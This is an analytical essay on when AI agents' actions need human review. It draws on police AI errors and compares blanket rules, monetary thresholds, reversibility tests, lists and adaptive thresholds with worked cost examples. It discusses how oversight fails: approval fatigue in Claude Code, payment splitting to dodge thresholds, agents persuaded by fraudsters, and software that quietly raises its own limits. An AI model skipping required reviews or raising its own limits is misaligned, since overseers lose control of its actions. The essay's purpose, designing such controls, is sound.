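A mistaken number-plate alert can put innocent people in danger, though these alerts look routine because the software reads most plates correctly. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four girls at gunpoint, the youngest six years old, because a plate reader had flagged her car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. An officer who compared the state and vehicle type would have found the mistake in seconds. The city later paid $1.9 million to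 settle the family's lawsuit. The case supports the argument that these alerts should not be treated as routine, but the remedy is to compare the state and vehicle type before the stop, not to conduct a long review of every alert.

### Face matches

In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States. More have emerged since, and nobody has a complete count. In April 2025, New York police arrested a man who was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the person the victim had described. His phone's location data later suggested he had been miles away.

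Police already had the victim's description, so they needed evidence that did not come from the photo, rather than a better comparison of faces. Under Detroit's settlement with Williams, the city's police may no longer arrest someone on the basis of a face match alone, or show a witness a photo line-up based on a match without other evidence linking the person to the crime. The line-up restriction matters because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so an honest witness may well pick the same wrong person.

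Checking each match would not reveal every problem. Jorgensen and colleagues report that Essex Police paused live face recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people. At a setting that avoided false matches of Black people, the system more often missed wanted people who were not Black. As a result, Black people on the watchlist were more likely to face arrest than others on it. An officer who checked every match correctly would not notice this, because missed people produce no alert to review.

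In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the face recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police, holding that it constrained officers enough to satisfy human rights law. Participants in the workshop had accepted live face recognition only on conditions such as limiting it to serious crimes, which again suggests strict rules for particular uses rather than one rule for all uses.

### Reports that AI drafts

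A police report can determine whether prosecutors charge someone, and an officer may rely on it in court a year later, when she has forgotten the details. Software can now draft these reports from body camera audio. Officers in New Jersey towns including Mount Holly and Eastampton rely on such software, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

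Officers in Heber City, Utah, found that an AI-drafted police report described one of them turning into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. An officer would notice that error before signing the report. A draft that says a suspect "reached for" his pocket when he only looked at it is far more dangerous, because the claim is plausible and may justify a search.

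California and Utah have passed laws requiring disclosure and accuracy safeguards for these drafts, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, the report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and record who used the software and what footage it drew on. Utah requires a disclosure and the officer's confirmation that she has checked the report for accuracy.

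California's rule about drafts is useful because it lets a defence lawyer compare the AI's first draft with the final report. If the officer changed nothing in a long report, the lawyer can ask whether she read it. EFF found in 2025 that a popular drafting tool from Axon, a large police supplier, did not save its first drafts. Both laws cover one kind of document, the AI-assisted police report, and apply to every one, whether it concerns a murder or a stolen bicycle. They work without long reviews because the officer was usually there and can check the draft against her own memory.

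AI drafting may not save officers time. In a randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department, published in 2024, officers with AI drafts finished their reports no faster than those without. If that result is typical, a force would lose little of the time saved by drafting if it required a careful check.

### Police agents in 2026

Most of the police AI that sources describe in 2026 still drafts, searches or flags, and leaves the next step to a person. There seems to be no public count of forces that let an agent act on its own. Two English forces, Thames Valley and Hampshire, introduced an assistant called Bobbi in late 2025 that answers the public's non-emergency questions and passes those it cannot handle to staff. The main danger is that Bobbi may not recognise when someone is in trouble. A police officer might hear fear in a person's voice, but a short typed question gives the software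 little sign of it.

Another product, Overwatch, goes much further. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a county in Arizona had paid for it to create AI personas that exchange messages with suspected criminals online. Sending a message isn't coercive, so a rule that required advance approval only for coercive steps wouldn't cover it. But the recipient doesn't know that she is talking to software or that the police are behind it, and her replies may become evidence. The graded rule should therefore also require approval for covert contact, before the first message is sent.

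## Blanket rules and monetary thresholds compared

A police force that needs approval before its agent covertly contacts a suspect knows exactly when to ask. If only "serious" steps needed approval, a detective and a judge could reasonably disagree about whether a first message counted. Lawyers call the precise requirement a rule, or bright line, and the vaguer one a standard. A $5,000 payment limit is a rule. OpenAI's requirement of human review for "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" is closer to a standard, because someone has to judge which actions are high-stakes.

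### What a bright line buys

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of legal commands, Kaplow argues that rules typically take more work to create than standards, because someone must decide the answers in advance, while standards take more work each time someone has to interpret one. A rule is therefore more worthwhile the more often people use it. A bank whose agent acts 10,000 times a day can spend a month choosing a limit, but it can't separately judge whether each action is serious.

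Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what a command requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act. A bank's engineers can build a $5,000 limit into the payment software, but to build in "high-stakes" they would first have to write a more specific rule themselves.

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how precise a command is from when someone decides what it requires. Blanket rules and monetary thresholds are both bright lines, with requirements set in advance, so they differ only in precision. "Review everything the agent does" draws no distinctions among the agent's actions, a single monetary limit draws one, and a table with a limit for each kind of payment may draw dozens.

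Any such rule will get some cases wrong. A minimum driving age exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some 15-year-olds who would drive well and allows some adults who drive badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses this example to explain that a rule is a generalisation people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. If the police let sensible 15-year-olds drive, the age limit would be only a rule of thumb. He adds that large categories are more likely to give wrong results than small ones, which counts against blanket rules.

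A rule is worth having despite its mistakes because it determines who decides. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. An officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles per hour has less power than one told to "ensure safe driving". A payment limit likewise takes a decision away from the agent, which a fraudster might persuade to pay, and gives it to whoever set the limit.

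Schauer also discusses a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a guide dog seems to take less authority than extending the ban to bears, although he warns that this depends on which mistakes one fears more. For AI agents, extending a rule takes less authority than making an exception, because an agent may ask for an extra review but should never skip a required one. A person should therefore grant any exemptions and record them. The philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book, explains that he does not consider rules defective for being over- or under-inclusive, but that counterexamples raise the question of whether to revise them. A record of exemptions would supply those counterexamples.

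### Everything, or everything above a sum

A monetary threshold flags some actions that don't need review and misses some that do, as the bank's 5,000-dollar limit did. A blanket rule covers every action in its field but misses similar cases outside it. Under a blanket rule for policing, if a police agent and a council's housing agent misread the same name on the same document, only the police agent's mistake gets a review.

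Both triggers are easy to apply. Under a blanket rule, the software only has to identify which organisation or department the agent works for. An amount trigger needs a number, and some actions have more than one. A two-year subscription at 200 dollars a month could count as a 200-dollar action or a 4,800-dollar one. Raising a customer's credit limit by 5,000 dollars moves no money, but it lets her borrow up to that much more. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* counts the change in the limit as the size of the action, which is cautious because many customers will never borrow the full amount.

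People can get around either kind of rule. They can avoid a monetary threshold by splitting a payment into smaller ones, unless the software adds them together. Splitting doesn't help under a blanket rule, but people can move the work outside the field the rule covers. For example, a police force could buy analysis from a private company whose agents aren't covered. A legislature could prevent this by applying the rule to any work an agent does on the force's behalf.

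A blanket rule needs little upkeep, which suits a small police force with nobody to maintain a table of limits. Monetary thresholds lose value through inflation, and each new kind of action needs its own. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that an institution must own and document its thresholds, so someone must be able to explain why the limit for refunds is 300 dollars and not 500. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one becomes a maintenance burden.

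The people affected may find a blanket rule easier to accept, since nobody has to tell them that their case was too small for human review. A monetary threshold gives the most human attention to the customers who move the most money. Someone with 600 dollars in the bank will never reach a 1,000-dollar threshold, however badly a mistake hurts her. But a blanket rule makes everyone wait, and a person who learns that a reviewer spent half a minute on her case may feel that she didn't get the review she was promised.

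The main problem with blanket rules is keeping reviewers attentive, and programming agents provide some evidence of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code's default mode asked the user about every action, while its rival Cursor asked only when it estimated that the risk was high. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans so that a model checks the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit.

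The software vendor Hyrax gives more detail on Anthropic's test. People caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the model blocked 89 per cent of them. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read more carefully when they face fewer and larger decisions. The comparison is imperfect because someone may reject a plan as clumsy rather than dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its users less. Still, one would expect blocking to fall within a session under a blanket rule.

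### A day with 10,000 actions

Attention can matter a lot. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, whatever their size.

| Actions a day | At stake in each | Wrong actions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | $50 | 190 | $9,500 |
| 450 | $1,000 | 9 | $9,000 |
| 50 | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 |
| **10,000** | | **200** | **$38,500** |

The reviewers have 5,000 minutes a day, which is about ten people's working time. Under a blanket rule, they can spend half a minute on each action. If they catch 10 per cent of the errors, they save 3,850 dollars. With a threshold of 1,000 dollars, they review only 500 actions, for ten minutes each. The errors in those actions would cost 29,000 dollars, so if the reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, they save 17,400 dollars.

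The blanket rule catches more errors, about 20 a day compared with 6, but the monetary threshold saves over four times as much money because the errors it catches are large. A manager who judged reviewers by how many errors they corrected would therefore choose the wrong design.

So far the example assumes that the amount shows everything at stake. Suppose the 9,500 small actions also carry a hidden expected loss of *X* dollars a day, for instance because some of them lead to a wrongful stop. The hurried reviewers catch a tenth of that loss too, so the blanket rule saves 3,850 + 0.10*X*. The threshold still saves 17,400, because nobody looks at the small actions. The blanket rule therefore saves more once

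0.10*X* > 17,400 − 3,850, or *X* > 135,500 dollars a day

Spread over the 190 small actions that go wrong, this is a hidden loss of about 713 dollars each.

### What drives the result

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption changed | Blanket rule saves more once *X* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $135,500 |
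| Half-minute reviews catch 13.6% of errors | $89,400 |
| Half-minute reviews catch 5% | $309,500 |
| Half-minute reviews catch 10% of visible losses but 2% of hidden ones | $677,500 |
| Ten-minute reviews catch only 30% | $48,500 |
| Reviewers wrongly stop 1% of correct actions, at $100 each | $228,600 |
| The 500 larger actions go wrong only 0.2% of the time | $5,000 |

The comparison depends most on the error rate for large actions. If a bank's software already checks large payments closely enough to make errors in them ten times rarer, a ten-minute review would prevent little further loss. A bank should therefore measure error rates separately for large and small actions before it chooses a threshold.

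Wrongful stops are also a bigger problem under the blanket rule, because its reviewers handle far more correct actions. At the rate in the table, they would stop 98 correct actions a day, compared with about 5 under the threshold. If there were no hidden losses, the blanket rule would then do more harm than good.

For payments, a monetary threshold generally does better than a blanket rule in these calculations. A few wrong 50-dollar payments do much more than 50 dollars of damage, for example when an insurance premium goes unpaid just before a fire. But the average damage would have to be fourteen times the payment for the blanket rule to be better, and most people who go without 50 dollars for a week lose little else.

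Policing may be different. Suppose the small actions are record searches and alerts, and one in 21,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, or about one arrest every 2.2 days. If each arrest does $300,000 of harm, the amount Detroit paid Robert Williams, *X* is already at the break-even point. The federal compensation rate implies a value of only $171 for 30 hours in custody. At that value, wrongful arrests could never change which design is better, even if all 190 of the agent's daily small errors led to one. The choice between the designs then depends on the dollar value assigned to a wrongful arrest, which people can't agree on.

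The case for reviewing everything also depends on whether a quick look can reveal the error. An officer can spot a mistaken plate alert in seconds, but she can't find an omission from a summary in half a minute, and the figure of 677,500 dollars is more realistic for errors that take longer to find. Reviewing everything is easier to justify for plate alerts than for summaries, even though a summary can do just as much damage.

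Reviewers could also vary how long they spend on each action. Suppose they give ten minutes to each of the 50 largest actions, and half a minute to all 450 of the 1,000-dollar actions and to as many small ones as they have time for. They would cover 9,050 actions and save 13,755 dollars plus 9 per cent of *X*. This beats the 1,000-dollar threshold once *X* exceeds 40,500, and it beats the blanket rule until *X* is close to a million. At the value of *X* where both simple designs save 17,400 dollars, this one saves 25,950. It works only if reviewers don't start skimming the large actions after hours of half-minute checks, so it may be better to give the two jobs to different people.

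### A sum combined with reversibility

A monetary threshold does not trigger review when an agent deletes a customer's only copy of her records, because deleting a file moves no money. Adding a test for reversibility fixes this, but it can make the amount irrelevant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a policy in code that covers 84 combinations of circumstances. The agent may act alone in 7, needs human review in 42 and may not act in 35. When the instruction comes from a trusted source, the agent may read and draft at any value, and may update records below a set value. Every order, payment and deletion goes to a person because it is irreversible, so a payment of one rupee needs review just as a payment of one million does.

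*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the same difficulty. Its agent must ask a person for approval when its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The guide lists purchases among its irreversible actions, so a purchase needs approval regardless of the spending limit. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a procurement agent holds a $45,000 order because it is irreversible and above a $10,000 threshold. A $4,500 order would have been a better test, since it is just as irreversible but falls below the threshold.

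If all 10,000 actions in the invented example were irreversible payments, a rule to review anything irreversible would have the same effect as the blanket rule, with every action getting a half-minute review. A bank can avoid this by setting two review thresholds, say $1,000 for payments it can't recall and $10,000 for those it can. Deletions and other irreversible actions with no dollar amount would still need a separate rule.

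The bank must also decide how quickly an action has to be undoable to count as reversible. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes that anything an agent does alone should be reversible in under five minutes. This is a design target, and he reports no measurements. A time limit is still useful because many actions are reversible only in principle. A declined card is easy to reinstate, but a customer who needed insulin may already have left the pharmacy. Neither the amount of money nor a reversibility test would have flagged that refusal for review.

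### A sum combined with a list

A list of actions that always need review covers harms that have no price. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* includes examples such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process and releasing sensitive information outside the organisation. It also includes high-value transactions, so a monetary threshold is still useful for ordinary payments.

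A good list can save far more than either simple design. Suppose *X* is 135,500 dollars, and 200 of the 9,500 small actions account for 80 per cent of it. If the organisation can name those 200 in advance, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each and still have time for all 50 of the largest actions and 250 of the 1,000-dollar ones. With the same catch rate of 60 per cent, reviewers would save about 80,000 dollars a day.

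A list of actions that require review works only if whoever writes it knows which actions can cause harm. If the agent gets a new tool that can close accounts and nobody adds it to the list, the agent can use it without review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a safer arrangement, which is a blanket rule with exemptions. The software blocks forbidden actions, allows those on a list of safe ones, and sends everything else to a person. A forgotten action then gets an unnecessary review instead of none.

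Even that arrangement has a gap in policing, because writing an incident summary would probably be on the safe list. The software would also have to require human review before the summary could be used against someone.

### Random review below the line

An organisation that relies on a threshold can't estimate *X*, and so can't know whether the threshold suits it, unless it reviews some small actions. Suppose reviewers in the example spend 500 of their 5,000 minutes on 50 small actions chosen at random. They have to skip 50 of the 1,000-dollar actions, which costs about 600 dollars a day in missed savings. After 20 days they have reviewed 1,000 small actions and found about 12 of the roughly 20 errors among them, which is enough to show whether the usual error costs 50 dollars or 700.

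The sample is a poor way to detect rare disasters. If one in 21,000 small actions leads to a wrongful arrest, the sample would take 420 days on average to include one. A police force that found nothing alarming in its first year might conclude that its threshold was safe, when the sample was too small to reveal the harm. The force would learn more by tracing known wrongful arrests back through the log.

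Random selection can also keep reviewers in practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, so that they keep the skills needed to judge the agent's work. It also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Reviewers then still have ten minutes for each review on a busy day, although customers wait longer.

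### Thresholds that move with the error rate

A fixed monetary threshold becomes outdated as the agent changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements when an agent's measured performance justifies it, so that more autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

Suppose the error rate of the agent in the example falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent for actions of every size. Reviewing the same 500 actions would then save 1,740 dollars a day but cost 3,000, at 6 dollars a review. Raising the threshold to 5,000 dollars would leave only the 50 largest actions to review, which would cost 300 dollars and save 1,200. An adjustable threshold thus frees reviewers from checks that cost more than they save, and it can bring those checks back if the agent gets worse.

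As with any limit that depends on a good record, it is hard to gather enough evidence. Even if reviewers miss nothing, showing an error rate below 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 checks without an error, or 30 days at 50 checks a day. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* has the reliability claim for an agent that handles financial-crime alerts expire after one month, or sooner if anyone makes a material change to the model or its tools. The bank would therefore have to start gathering evidence again as soon as it had enough.

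A threshold that moves with the agent's error rate also gives people a reason not to find errors. If a low error rate gives a team more freedom and less work, people outside the team should measure it. A low average error rate is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes, so the list of actions that always need review should stay in place however good the agent's record becomes.

By contrast, *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* keeps its ceiling fixed even if the agent's behaviour drifts. This is sensible, because software that adjusts its own limits can raise them step by step without anyone deciding to. A bank can get most of the benefits of both approaches if it lets software lower the limit as soon as errors rise but allows only a named person to raise it. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give a reason for this asymmetry in their work on whole roles: an organisation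 can always automate later, but it may not be able to undo the damage from automating too soon. Such caution slows service, which matters little for a 20,000-dollar payment but a great deal for an emergency call.
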